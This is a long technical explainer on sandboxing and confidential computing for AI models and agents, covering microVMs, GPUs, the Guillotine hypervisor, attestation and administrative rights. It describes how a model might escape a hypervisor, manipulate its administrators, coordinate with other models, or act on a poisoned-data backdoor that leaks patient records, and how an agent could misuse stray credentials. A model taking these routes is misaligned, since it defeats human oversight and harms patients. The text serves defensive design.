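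Memory needs a separate mechanism, because a guest reads and writes memory constantly and a VM exit each time would be far too slow. Operating systems divide memory into pages, commonly of 4 kilobytes, and use page tables to record where each page of a program is in physical memory. A VM has two layers of these tables. The guest's kernel controls the first and the hypervisor controls the second.

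Suppose a program in the guest reads its page 7. The guest's table maps this to page 120 of the guest's memory. The hypervisor's table maps that to page 90,310 of the physical machine, and the processor reads from there. If an intruder with full control of the guest changes the first table to point to page 5,000,000, which the hypervisor never assigned, the processor finds no entry in the second table and triggers a VM exit. The intruder cannot reach physical pages outside the guest's allotment by changing the first table, because the processor still translates every page number in it through the second.

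The extra layer slows lookups. With the usual four-level tables, one lookup can need up to 24 memory reads instead of 4, but the processor avoids most lookups by caching recent results.

A guest reaches disks and networks through virtual devices. It writes a request, such as "read block 300", into an agreed area of its memory and signals the monitor. The monitor checks the request, reads the corresponding part of a file on the host and puts the result back. The guest never touches the physical disk, but the monitor has to interpret data that a hostile guest may have written, and a mistake in doing so is a likely way for the guest to escape. Firecracker 1.14.4 fixed a mistake of this kind in its virtual random-number device, where a guest could construct a request that made the host allocate more memory than the guest had supplied.

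Isolation also depends on which virtual devices the guest is given. Firecracker offers guests raw disk blocks instead of shared folders, which keeps much of the host's file-handling code out of their reach. libkrun, a library for building microVMs into other programs, supports shared folders, but its documentation warns that it provides no protection against a guest that tries to reach other directories on the host. The documentation advises treating the guest and the monitor as "a single entity" and using the host's own security features to confine both. If the hospital shared a folder of discharge letters this way without confining them, the agent might be able to read much more than the letters.

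The same caution applies to any rule that the guest could be left to enforce. Edera, which sells competing isolation software, argues in *CVE-2026-24834*, its discussion of a 2026 vulnerability, that the hypervisor should itself reject forbidden writes, even if the guest's kernel would allow them.

To save the processor work, a disk controller or GPU reads and writes memory directly, without going through the processor's page tables. A guest in control of such a device could make it copy data from anywhere in the machine's memory. The input–output memory management unit (IOMMU), which sits between devices and memory, prevents this by checking every access against tables that the host controls. A device assigned to one guest can then reach only the memory the host has mapped for it.

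### What changes when the guest needs a GPU

A large model needs a GPU or a similar accelerator to run at a useful speed, and GPUs fit poorly into an isolation design built around a few simple devices.

When a container uses a GPU, the GPU's driver runs in the host's kernel. Programs reach the driver mostly through ioctl, a system call whose meaning depends on the device, and gVisor gives ioctl as an example of a call that can make a secure filter impossible to write. GPU drivers are very large, and a flaw in one can give a program in the container control of the host.

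With GPU passthrough, the host assigns a whole physical GPU to one VM. The driver runs in the guest's kernel, so a flaw in it exposes only the guest. But the guest can send any command to the hardware. A modern GPU contains small processors running firmware (built-in software), and the IOMMU restricts only the memory the GPU can reach, so it cannot prevent a guest from attacking that firmware. If an intruder altered the firmware, the change might survive until the next customer received the card. The cloud operator therefore has to reset and check each GPU between customers, and has to trust the GPU's manufacturer for much of that check.

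Passthrough also makes a microVM less memory-efficient. The host usually has to reserve all of the guest's memory while the guest runs, because the GPU may write to any of it without warning. This prevents the host from overcommitting memory as Lambda does. Models too large for one GPU need their GPUs to exchange data quickly. Cloud Hypervisor 38 lets devices assigned to the same VM transfer data directly to each other, according to Phoronix's *Cloud Hypervisor 38 Brings Extended CPU Affinity, Improved VFIO Device Support*.

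The other option is a virtual GPU, such as libkrun's, which forwards the guest's commands to the host for execution. The guest does not control the card, but the host has to process a complicated stream of commands from the guest, which again exposes the host's driver to attack.

Support for GPUs in lightweight VMs is recent and uneven. When Red Hat described running models in libkrun microVMs in July 2025, they worked mainly with CPUs, and GPU support was still in development. Unikraft's *Release 12* offers what the company calls a first iteration of GPU passthrough, with at most one GPU per instance. On Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, passing NVIDIA GPUs to VMs through the newer method of device allocation depends on features that are still in alpha and off by default, according to Kubernetes' *KubeVirt VFIO GPU passthrough*. Firecracker's developers originally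 removed GPU support, and added optional support for PCI, the standard connection for GPUs, only in version 1.13.

An operator can avoid much of this difficulty for an agent by running the model and the code it writes in separate VMs. The serving software, which people chose and can inspect, runs in one VM with the GPU, and the agent's shell runs in another that has no GPU. The model's text passes between them, and a small program turns it into commands. An injected instruction can still make the agent run a hostile program, but the program cannot send commands to the GPU without first exploiting a flaw in the serving software or the link between the VMs.

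This split suits the hospital's agent, because ordinary processors can search records and calculate averages. Fine-tuning needs the GPU, but the hospital chooses the program that runs on it. The split works less well for an agent that writes GPU code, because that code has to run on a GPU. It would be safer to run it on a spare GPU in a machine that holds no records.

### MicroVMs for code that a model writes

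Model-written code arrives unreviewed, often in large amounts, and needs broad freedom to install and run things. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, argues for microVMs because the agent uses its own small kernel and would have to break out of the VM monitor to reach the host. E2B and Vercel use Firecracker for their hosted agent sandboxes.

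*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security framework for agents on Kubernetes, treats a standard container as too weak for generated code and recommends either gVisor or Kata Containers, which runs containers inside lightweight VMs. A microVM also makes it easier to limit what the host exposes to the guest. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a system for running agents in microVMs, uses Firecracker partly because the host can give the guest only selected communication channels.

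*Sandlock* (2026) argues against starting a new microVM for each call an agent makes, because these calls are often very short. If a piece of Python runs for 50 milliseconds but must first wait 125 milliseconds for a microVM, startup takes about 70% of the total time. *Sandlock* instead confines an ordinary process using Linux features that need no administrative rights, and aims to start in under 10 milliseconds. It can also restrict individual web requests and preview changes to files before accepting them. Its weakness, as with containers, is that the process shares a kernel with the host.

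Start-up time matters more when the operator needs new sandboxes more often. If an agent keeps one microVM for a ten-minute session, a 125-millisecond start-up is about 0.02% of the session. Reinforcement learning may need a fresh environment for every attempt, but Firecracker can create up to 150 microVMs per second on one host. At that rate, creating a million would take just under two hours, and a training system would normally spread them over many hosts. Operators can also start VMs in advance. Lambda keeps a small pool ready, and Agache and colleagues calculate that one spare is enough for every eight new VMs per second.

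Reusing a VM saves time but carries over whatever the last task left behind. Lambda reuses VMs for the same customer's function, so a counter in the function's memory keeps rising from one request to the next. For an agent, the leftovers could include a patient's file or a malicious script. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a separate, temporary sandbox for each session.

Slow input and output may be a bigger practical drawback for coding work. In the 2020 tests, a Firecracker guest managed about 13,000 small disk reads per second on hardware capable of 340,000, and about 15 gigabits per second over a virtual network connection that could carry 44. Small reads slowed the most, and compiling a large program involves reading thousands of small files. Agache and colleagues expected to improve both figures, so the tests are a better guide to where slowdowns occur than to how large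 they are now.

MicroVMs are probably the right default for the hospital's shell, since doctors' sessions last minutes and the data is sensitive. But the hospital rents a VM, and it can run a microVM inside it only if the cloud operator permits nested virtualisation. Without that permission, gVisor is the more practical choice because its default mode needs no virtualisation hardware.

### Guillotine: a hypervisor for a hostile model

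Designers of ordinary hypervisors usually assume that the attacker is a person who has rented a VM. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) instead considers a finished model that may try to escape, by accident or on purpose. The paper focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means models that match or exceed human reasoning, and on harm on the scale of human extinction.

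Mickens and colleagues assume that training cannot guarantee that a model will behave, so it needs a sandbox as well. They also assume that a capable model might study the hypervisor and the hardware under it to find a way out. It might also try to rewrite itself to become more capable, or manipulate the people in charge of it. Finally, they assume that some detector, which they leave mostly unspecified, can recognise misbehaviour in time for the hypervisor to act.

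On an ordinary server, the hypervisor and its guests take turns on the same processor cores. The hypervisor's work leaves traces in caches and other internal structures, which a guest can sometimes infer from timing. Guillotine therefore has two kinds of core. Model cores run only the model's code, while hypervisor cores run only the hypervisor and have separate memory and caches. No wiring connects a model core to the hypervisor's memory, so the second layer of page tables is unnecessary. Hypervisor cores, however, have private connections to the model's side and can pause a model core, read and change its contents, run it one instruction at a time, erase its caches or cut its power. They can also stop it from creating new executable memory, which Mickens and colleagues intend as a barrier to self-modification.

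The model reaches devices only through what the paper calls ports. To use a GPU or a network card, a model core writes a request in a shared area of memory and interrupts a hypervisor core, which examines the request, operates the device and returns the result. The hypervisor limits the rate of interrupts so that the model cannot overwhelm it. The design forbids assigning devices directly to the model, as in GPU passthrough, so the hypervisor can log all traffic for the detector. Mickens and colleagues want the hypervisor to be small enough that its code can be mathematically proven correct.

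Under Guillotine's network rules, a hypervisor identifies itself as a Guillotine hypervisor in its security certificate, so that other computers know they are dealing with a potentially dangerous model. It also refuses connections from other Guillotine hypervisors, to keep models from working together to improve themselves. This blocks only direct contact, since two models with access to the same public website could leave messages for each other there.

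Guillotine has six levels of isolation:

1. Standard: the model uses its ports under the normal restrictions.
2. Probation: the hypervisor limits inputs or outputs, or records more of them.
3. Severed: all ports close, but the model stays powered for examination.
4. Offline: the cores lose power, and switches physically disconnect the cables.
5. Decapitation: the system damages the cables, so somebody has to replace them.
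6. Immolation: fire, flooding, an electromagnetic pulse or some other physical means destroys the installation.

The hypervisor can move the model to a stricter level on its own but never to a looser one. Seven administrators control the console. Loosening the restrictions takes five votes, and tightening them takes three. A manipulative model would have to win over five administrators to be released. It would also need five to block a shutdown, because any three can order one. If the console and the hypervisor lose contact, the system goes offline automatically.

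Some of these measures would be useful even if a model could not attack the hardware it runs on. An agent can follow malicious instructions in a referral letter without understanding its processor, and the hospital would still benefit from a complete log, a narrow route to each device and a switch that cuts the network. Separate cores also have a conventional justification. Amazon already disables a feature that lets two tasks share a core at once, because one customer might use it to spy on another. The case for new silicon depends on the stronger claim that a model could exploit such leaks against the hypervisor and that existing countermeasures would fail. Mickens and colleagues do not demonstrate this, and they acknowledge that AGI did not exist when they wrote and that their discussion of its harms is speculative.

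Even with a ban on new executable memory, an agent could write and run new programs in an interpreted language such as Python. The interpreter is already executable and treats the programs it runs as data, so they require no new machine code. Model weights are also data, and although Mickens and colleagues mention protecting the memory that holds them, their detailed mechanism covers executable pages. The ban would also disrupt legitimate software that compiles code as it runs, including some programs for serving models.

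GPUs are a harder problem for the design because they do most of a model's computation. The hypervisor can check which memory a GPU request refers to, but the request may contain a whole program, and deciding whether an arbitrary program is harmless is far harder than checking an address. Sending requests through the hypervisor also takes time. If a model makes 500 GPU requests to produce a token and the hypervisor adds 10 microseconds to each, the token takes 5 milliseconds longer, a 25% increase for a model that otherwise produces 50 tokens a second. Grouping requests would reduce the delay, but the hypervisor would have to assess larger programs at once.

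The detector is part of Guillotine's trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. If the detector is a neural network, nobody can prove it correct in the way they might prove the hypervisor correct. If it missed something, the port restrictions would still apply, but the later isolation levels would take effect only if an administrator noticed.

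*Guillotine* is a workshop paper with no prototype or cost figures, though it concedes that the design would make models more expensive to run. Its separate cores need processors that have not yet been developed. Mickens and colleagues want regulators to require such systems for models that pose systemic risks, inspect the buildings in person, and reduce the legal liability of companies that comply. That might make sense for a handful of very powerful models, but it would be hard to justify for a hospital's letter-writing agent. The automatic shutdown would also cut doctors off from the service whenever the connection to the console broke.

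A cheaper arrangement provides part of the benefit with ordinary equipment. The operator runs the model on a dedicated machine and puts the network controls and a remote switch for that machine's power on a second one. The two machines share no processor or memory, so a model that took over the first would still have to attack the second across the network. The operator cannot pause the model mid-calculation to examine it, but that ability is valuable mainly to someone with a detector that can interpret what it finds.

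Guillotine would also leave the hospital more exposed to the cloud operator. Its hypervisor cores can read the model's memory and everything that passes through its ports, so anyone who controls those cores can read the patients' records. The voting rules govern changes to the isolation level, but the paper proposes no vote before an administrator looks at the data.

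## Confidential virtual machines and GPUs: keeping the host out

A confidential VM serves only to protect its contents from the host, whereas an ordinary sandbox leaves them exposed to the cloud operator. An administrator with full rights on the host can still switch off the hospital's VM, but should get only encrypted data by copying its memory.

### Encrypted memory and page ownership

AMD sells confidential virtual machine technology as SEV-SNP, Intel as TDX and IBM as Secure Execution. Arm, which designs processors for other companies to make, calls its version CCA.

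AMD's design assumes the worst case, in which the hypervisor can read and write any host memory, change the page tables, inject interrupts, and pause or copy the guest (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*).

The first defence is to encrypt each VM's memory with a separate key. A small secure processor on the same chip, with its own firmware, generates a random key when the VM starts and loads it into the memory controller, which does the encryption. Even VMs started from identical images get different keys, and the hypervisor never holds the keys. The processor also encrypts the guest's registers, the small stores that hold the values it is working on, whenever control passes to the hypervisor.

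Encryption alone doesn't prevent tampering. Suppose the guest's page 120 lists the staff who may read psychiatric notes, and the hospital removes a name. A hostile hypervisor that had saved the old encrypted page could put it back, and the guest would decrypt it without detecting the change. To counter this, AMD uses a Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of each physical page and which guest page it holds, according to *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026).

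In the earlier page-table example, guest page 120 was in physical page 90,310, and the Reverse Map Table would record that pairing. If the hypervisor redirects page 120 to physical page 90,311, the processor finds a mismatch and raises a fault. If the hypervisor tries to write the old copy into page 90,310, the processor refuses because the page belongs to the guest. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), AMD added these memory integrity checks only in the third generation of its confidential VM technology, after adding register encryption in the second.

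Intel puts a small trusted program, the TDX Module, between the hypervisor and the guest. It runs in a special processor mode from reserved memory, and the hypervisor has to call it to carry out operations on a confidential VM. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) states that only this module and the VM itself may read or write the VM's memory.

Arm's hardware divides the machine into four "worlds" and checks on every memory access whether the requester's world may use that page. One world is for confidential VMs. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) describes the lightweight firmware that runs there, the Realm Management Monitor, which maintains the second layer of page tables. AMD instead lets the hypervisor edit those tables and checks the result.

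IBM's trusted monitor is firmware called the ultravisor. The customer can encrypt the VM's boot image in advance so that only chosen machines can open it. Bokkasam and D (2026), who work for IBM, write in *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* that Secure Execution encrypts a workload's memory with keys that neither the hypervisor nor the system's administrators can obtain.

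All four designs shrink the trusted computing base without removing it. A customer of SEV-SNP no longer has to trust the host's operating system, management tools or staff, but still has to trust AMD's chips, firmware and key service. Asad and colleagues describe this as trading trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one. That trust has already failed once, when researchers chained firmware flaws on first-generation SEV-SNP processors to extract a root secret, which let them forge attestation reports. The customer also has to trust whoever houses the machine not to attack it physically (a later section covers this risk). Memory encryption doesn't protect data once it leaves memory, so the guest has to encrypt its own disk and network traffic.

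### From a signed report to a released key

Even with encrypted memory, the hospital needs to verify what is running inside the VM, because the cloud operator starts the machine and could use an altered image that copies every record it receives. The hospital therefore sends its records encrypted and withholds the key until the VM provides proof of what it started with. The developer can do the same with the weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) calls this mutual attestation, in which the model's owner checks the environment before releasing the weights and the user checks that approved software will handle the data.

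On an AMD machine, the hospital's side of the exchange could go like this:

1. The hospital and the developer agree on a VM image and calculate its expected measurement. This is a cryptographic hash, which changes completely if even one bit of the image changes.
2. The cloud operator starts the VM. The secure processor hashes the initial contents of its memory and keeps the result where the hypervisor can't alter it.
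3. The guest creates a temporary pair of keys. The public key can only encrypt, and the private key, which decrypts, stays in protected memory.
4. The hospital's key server sends the guest a random number that it has never used before.
5. The guest asks the secure processor for a report. The processor signs a statement containing the measurement, its firmware version, and a hash of the random number and the guest's public key.
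6. The key server checks the signature, the random number, the firmware version and whether debugging is off. It then compares the measurement with the expected value.
7. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the records key with the guest's public key and sends it. Only the guest can open it.

The host carries all these messages, so each check must work even if the host tampers with them. If the signed report didn't cover the public key, the host could substitute its own and receive the records key. The random number is a freshness challenge. Without it, an intruder who had stolen the private key of last month's VM could replay that VM's old report and collect the records key.

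The signature on the report is only as trustworthy as the chain of keys behind it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential VMs in public clouds, traces that chain from the key that signs the report through an intermediate AMD key to AMD's root key. One type of signing key is derived from secrets unique to the chip and changes with the firmware version. *SNPGuard* (2024) explains that this lets a verifier confirm that the platform is up to date. The hospital should reject old firmware versions, because a genuine signature from firmware with a known flaw proves much less.

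Several mistakes can let an attacker defeat the procedure without breaking any cryptography. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a withdrawn image stays on the list of accepted measurements, an attacker can start that image, pass attestation, and exploit its known flaw once the keys arrive. They also point out that anyone allowed to edit the key server's policy can in effect decrypt the data. If the hospital uses the cloud operator's key service, an attacker with a stolen administrator account might be able to add a rule and decrypt the records. A key server on the hospital's premises avoids this, but the hospital then has to secure the server and write the verification code correctly.

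The hospital also needs to be able to trust the expected value. If the developer builds the image alone, the hospital can't tell whether the image matches the source code it audited. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which both parties compile the same source separately and compare the results bit by bit.

Software that loads after the start needs a further record. Arm's attestation token, according to *Sharing is caring* (2026), holds an initial measurement and a set of extensible ones. Systems usually extend a measurement by hashing each new component into the existing value:

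m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(component))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. The final value depends on every component and the loading order, so software that loads later can't erase its own entry.

This matters for a language model because its weights are usually loaded after startup. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the enclave program is a loader that can run many different models and contains none of the developer's secrets. Its measurement therefore identifies the loader but not the weights. A hospital that wants proof of which model it is using needs the loader to hash the weights and add the hash to an extensible measurement.

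### Bringing the GPU inside the boundary

GPU passthrough gives a guest control of a physical card, but the hospital's data would still be readable on the PCIe connection between processor and card, in the card's memory, and on NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs.

In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the GPU starts in a protected state and produces a signed report, which a verifier examines together with the VM's. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that the GPU releases its session keys only after these reports pass. The mode also disables detailed profiling and restricts precise timers, since both could reveal what the GPU is computing. This leaves engineers with fewer tools for finding out why a confidential service is slow.

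The GPU can't read the VM's encrypted memory directly, so the driver in the guest encrypts the data again and places it in a buffer in ordinary memory. The GPU then copies the data and decrypts it. The host can see the buffer but can't decrypt its contents, and any change to them can be detected. Inside the GPU, the data goes into what Red Hat calls the Compute Protected Region, where hardware firewalls block the host's access.

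The level of protection depends on the GPU's generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA's H100 encrypts neither its main memory nor its NVLink traffic. The card's firewalls still keep out the host's software, so the unencrypted memory matters mostly if an attacker has physical access to the card. The unencrypted NVLink is a more immediate problem for a model too large for one GPU, because the cards have to exchange data through the host's processor instead. According to the paper, the Blackwell generation (including the B100 and B200) adds encryption for both memory and NVLink traffic.

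A newer standard, TDISP, would let a device exchange data with the confidential guest without the intermediate buffer. Asad and Grunseid expect it to reduce the overhead of confidential mode, but it wasn't available on the system they tested.

IBM's equivalent is harder to assess. Bokkasam and D propose running models on IBM's Spyre accelerator card from inside a Secure Execution VM, with up to six cards and models of about 34 billion parameters. They say the prompt stays encrypted in memory throughout inference, but they don't explain how the card proves its identity or protects its own memory. They estimated their performance figures, including an answer in under two seconds.

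### Two designs and a small trusted loader

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare two ways of including an accelerator. In the first, the accelerator has native support, meaning it isolates its own memory, decrypts data internally and signs reports. Native support can work with one TEE or two. With one, only the accelerator holds the data key, and programs on the host's processor pass along data they can't decrypt. With two, a TEE on the processor decrypts the data, works on it, and encrypts it again for the accelerator. NVIDIA's arrangement with a confidential VM uses two TEEs.

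The second design connects a protected environment on the processor to an accelerator that lacks these features. Hardware or the hypervisor ensures that only the enclave can use the device, for example by reserving certain processor cores for it. Alternatively, the whole VM can be the TEE, with the accelerator attached, but then an entire operating system must be trusted. Either way, data travels to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that the approach is "not airtight".

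| | Native accelerator support | CPU enclave bridged to the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Data on the way to the accelerator | Encrypted | Unencrypted |
| Who proves the accelerator is genuine | The accelerator, with a signed report | The surrounding system has to vouch for it |
| What keeps other software away from the device | The accelerator's own hardware | Processor features or the hypervisor |
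| Main advantage | The host's software needs less trust | It works with accelerators that have no confidential mode |

The bridge is attractive to a company that already owns many accelerators of different makes. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a system the company was building on this pattern. Most of the software that serves the model stays outside the trusted part, where engineers can change it often. A small loader runs in a separate VM and is the only component that has access to decrypted data. It appears to the rest of the server as an accelerator, and it accepts encrypted input, decrypts it, passes it to the real accelerator and returns encrypted results.

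The loader runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which signs code after several engineers have reviewed it. This avoids a problem in *Guillotine*, whose hypervisor would have to judge whether each program a model sends to a GPU is harmless. Here people make that judgment beforehand, and the loader only has to check the signature, which is quick. Every new GPU program needs a review before it can run, which would be tiresome for researchers who write several a day but less so for a hospital running one model.

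An intruder who took over the large, frequently changed part of the server could send requests to the loader but could not read the weights or make the loader run unsigned code. Anthropic claims that confidentiality holds whatever the rest of the system does, provided the loader runs correctly. A trusted platform module (TPM) records a hash of each stage of start-up as evidence that the loader is running correctly, and a key server checks this evidence before releasing any keys.

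The system Anthropic described in June 2025, however, did not keep the host out. The company said that methods for sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator weren't well established, so it would rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the buildings. A hostile hypervisor could therefore still read the loader's memory. A separate server also decrypts each prompt to prepare it for the model, and Anthropic's description doesn't address that server's security. The design protects the weights from most of Anthropic's own software, which is valuable to a developer, but the hospital wants more protection than this from a cloud operator it doesn't trust.

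### What confidential mode costs

Published measurements of the slowdown range from almost nothing to more than a third. Three studies account for most of that range, and they used different hardware, software and loads.

Chrapek and colleagues rented one H100 with an AMD host on Microsoft's Azure and ran Llama2 7B, an older 7-billion-parameter model. Intel supplied hardware and funding for the wider study, which also covered Intel processors. Wang, Waqas and Smith used one H100 on Google's cloud for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (July 2026). Asad and Grunseid tested up to eight B200s on a machine they controlled, changing only the confidential settings between paired runs. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company with an interest in low figures, though they also report the high ones.

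| Study | Set-up | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100; Llama2 7B | 4.4–7.5% lower throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 under TDX; Mistral-7B | 15.0% lower throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | The same; Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200; Qwen3-8B on SGLang as shipped | 34–39% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200; a 72-billion-parameter model on patched SGLang | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% in the worst |
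| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s; a 229-billion-parameter model, tuned | About 1.5% on four, 3% on eight |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s | 11–13% longer per step; 24% in one run |

Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, measured relative to the confidential speed. Mistral-7B fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, a loss of 15.0% relative to the normal speed. Their percentages show how much extra confidential capacity would restore the original output, and they suggest reserving 15 to 25% more as a starting point. Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine, was off during their tests, so the results describe speed rather than a fully secured system.

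They also report that users waited 22 to 28% longer for the first token, but a service with spare capacity might see a much smaller delay. The test sent Mistral-7B ten requests per second, while in a separate test the same machine completed only about 1.5 per second. If the requests were of similar length, a long queue must have built up, and it probably accounted for most of the wait. The larger model ran out of capacity sooner in confidential mode, levelling off at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40.

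### Why batch size and GPU traffic set the price

Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode hardly affects the GPU's arithmetic. The overhead arises where data or commands cross an encrypted connection, and is the sum of two parts.

One is a fixed charge for every command. A processor tells a GPU what to do by submitting small programs, and each submission took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. The extra time per step, in which the model produces one token for every request in the batch, is therefore roughly:

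extra time = number of submissions × 12 microseconds

With vLLM and a batch of eight, a step took 4.51 milliseconds normally and 6.79 milliseconds in confidential mode. The extra 2.28 milliseconds corresponds to about 185 submissions and cut throughput by a third. A larger batch needs about the same number of submissions but more arithmetic, so each step takes longer. If a larger batch stretched the normal step to 20 milliseconds, the same 2.28 milliseconds would add only about 11%.

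Software can also reduce the number of submissions. A CUDA graph records a sequence of GPU operations so that the processor can launch them all at once. In a synthetic test with about 181 operations per step, confidential mode was 2.4 times slower when the processor sent them separately and 4% slower when it used a single graph.

Much of the 34 to 39% loss on stock software has a related cause. A serving program normally copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU starts on the next step. In confidential mode this copy held up all other work, and GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%. Moving the copy to a separate worker removed almost all of the loss. This patch wasn't yet standard in the serving programs tested, so a hospital that switched on confidential mode without it could well see the 34 to 39% loss.

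The rest of the overhead comes from traffic between GPUs. Encrypting NVLink reduced its bandwidth by 10 to 18%, and larger batches don't make this less significant because they send more data. The overhead depends on how much of each step the GPUs spend exchanging results. Under tensor parallelism, a common way to run large models, the GPUs split every layer between them and combine their partial results each time. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the overhead for the 229-billion-parameter model and kept 94% of the throughput.

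Most of this traffic occurs while the model reads the prompt, because the GPUs exchange results for all the prompt's tokens at once. With prompts of 1,024 tokens on eight GPUs, the penalty was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens, 7.0% for 1,024 and 1.1% for 2,048. Each figure comes from a single run, with an error of about two percentage points. For a discharge letter of about 700 words, the penalty would be near the middle figure. For an agent that reads long records and replies with short shell commands, it may be closer to the highest, unless the server can reuse its earlier work on the same text.

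GPUs constantly exchange data during training, so tuning helps less. A 41-billion-parameter model took 13% longer per step, and a mixture-of-experts model took 11% longer. A third run, which used 8-bit numbers to save time, took 24% longer, which is outside the "10 to 13%" range in Asad and Grunseid's summary. At 13%, ten hours of fine-tuning would take about eleven hours and twenty minutes, which the hospital could probably accept for an occasional job. Fine-tuning on a single GPU would avoid the NVLink overhead, but they didn't measure this.

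These percentages don't include all the overhead. Copying data onto a GPU was roughly 15 times slower in one test, which matters little for a model that stays loaded but a lot for a service that keeps swapping models. Confidential mode also blocks the usual direct transfers between GPUs in different machines. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long attestation or starting the VM takes.

For a small model with few users, the hospital might not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama2 7B on a single Intel processor under TDX and lost 5.5 to 10.7% of throughput compared with the same processor without virtualisation. Confidential GPUs cost up to twice as much per token as the processor for small batches, and about the same at a batch size of 128. Without a GPU, the hospital also doesn't have to verify a second device.

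### A correctly attested VM with a model that leaks

Suppose the hospital's VM image matches its expected measurement, the firmware is current, the GPU is genuine, and the key server releases the records key to the right VM. But someone has planted examples in the fine-tuning data that teach the model to send out a patient's file whenever a certain phrase appears. When a referral letter containing the phrase arrives, the agent uploads the patient's file to an outside address that its network rules allow.

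As in the earlier examples of a leak from an attested VM, every hardware protection still holds. Even a hash of the weights would match, because the hospital approved these weights. Asad and colleagues note more generally that a measurement is "identity, not behavior", and that an attestation report on an image with a hidden backdoor will be accurate.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic require that an enclave program use weights and prompts only as inference requires, and they rely on source-code audits to confirm this. Such audits work for a loader but not for behaviour planted in the weights. They also don't cover new programs that an agent with a shell writes after the audit.

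The cloud operator would struggle to notice the leak because it can see where the VM sends data and how much, but not the data's contents. *RealmEye* (2026), a paper on inspecting Arm's confidential VMs, notes that Arm's current host interface provides no way to monitor their security while they run. A monitor inside the VM could see more, but the agent might interfere with it if both run with the same rights.

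Attestation can still help indirectly, by proving that a restriction is in place. The hospital could approve only an image in which the model has no shell or network access of its own, and a simple program encrypts each answer for the doctor who asked. The key server would then withhold the records from any other arrangement, including one started by the cloud operator. The planted behaviour would remain, but the model could put the file only into an answer, so answers need their own check. Bokkasam and D describe their system as having "zero data egress" because everything runs on one machine, yet they scan its answers for personal details, since a model might repeat a patient's diagnosis by mistake.

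Once the hospital discovers the leak, it can remove the image's measurement and the hash of the weights from its accepted list. That prevents the next start but doesn't affect the VM already running, which has the key in its memory. To stop that VM quickly, the hospital may have to ask the cloud operator to disconnect it from the network or power it off.

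## Administrative rights that stop at the edge of the machine

Guest root lets the hospital change any file in its VM, but disconnecting the VM at the network switch or reading a neighbouring VM takes rights over equipment that the cloud operator controls. Likewise, an operator can let an agent install software and rewrite system settings inside a VM without giving it power over anything else, provided no mistake connects its rights inside the VM to rights outside it. Confining rights to the VM protects outside systems from the software inside, while limits on the machine's human administrators help to hide the VM's contents from them.

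### What an administrative right covers

An administrative right allows its holder to perform an action on a set of things, called the right's scope. The component that checks requests can grant rights only over what it controls. On Linux, the kernel skips most of its permission checks for root, the account with user ID 0. A virtual machine and its host each have their own kernel and root account, but the virtual machine's kernel can skip only its own checks.

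Containers share the host's kernel, so root (account 0) inside a container can be the same account as root on the host. Senges (2026), in *Deep-dive into the deployment of an on-premise low-privileged LLM server*, writes that this is Docker's default, and that any flaw in the isolation then risks giving a process the host's full rights. His team at the security company Synacktiv ran a language model under Podman, a similar program, and mapped the model server's account, user 1000 inside the container, to user 101000 on the host, which has no special rights there. The container had no network, and requests reached the server through a local socket. Senges concedes that a VM would probably isolate the server better, but the team chose containers because VMs would have been slower and harder to maintain, and because the surrounding network was already isolated.

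| Scope | What the right allows | Why guest root does not include it | A mistake that would connect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest root | Changing any file, program or setting in the VM | – | – |
| Host operating system | Reading and changing everything on the host that hardware does not protect | The host has its own kernel and accounts | The guest holds a login key for the host |
| Hypervisor | Creating, pausing and deleting VMs | The processor stops the guest when it attempts a reserved operation | The hypervisor's management interface accepts commands from the guest's network |
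| Firmware and remote management | Switching machines on and off, replacing their start-up software | A separate controller has its own accounts | The guest can reach the controller, which still has its factory password |
| Network configuration | Deciding which machines can communicate | The switches and their rules are outside the guest | The only firewall runs inside the guest, where root can turn it off |
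| Cloud identity | Starting machines, copying backups and changing permissions across a customer's account | The cloud service checks credentials, not user numbers | The VM carries a credential for the whole account |
| Storage keys | Decrypting disks and backups | A key server outside the guest releases them | One key opens every project's disk |

An operator can make the first kind of mistake with a management socket, a local connection point through which programs control the software that runs containers or VMs. Operators sometimes share Docker's socket with a container so that a program inside can start other containers. Docker runs as root on the host by default, so the program can use the socket to start a container with the host's whole disk attached. Docker allows this, so the program doesn't need to exploit a flaw.

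Reused credentials are harder to notice. An engineer might copy a private login key into the hospital's VM to transfer files and forget to delete it. An agent with guest root can then find the key and log in to any machine that accepts it. Cloud operators avoid storing some keys by giving each VM a temporary credential, which programs fetch from a local address. If the hospital gives the VM a role that can manage its whole cloud account, any program that can reach that address can copy the hospital's backups, often without being root.

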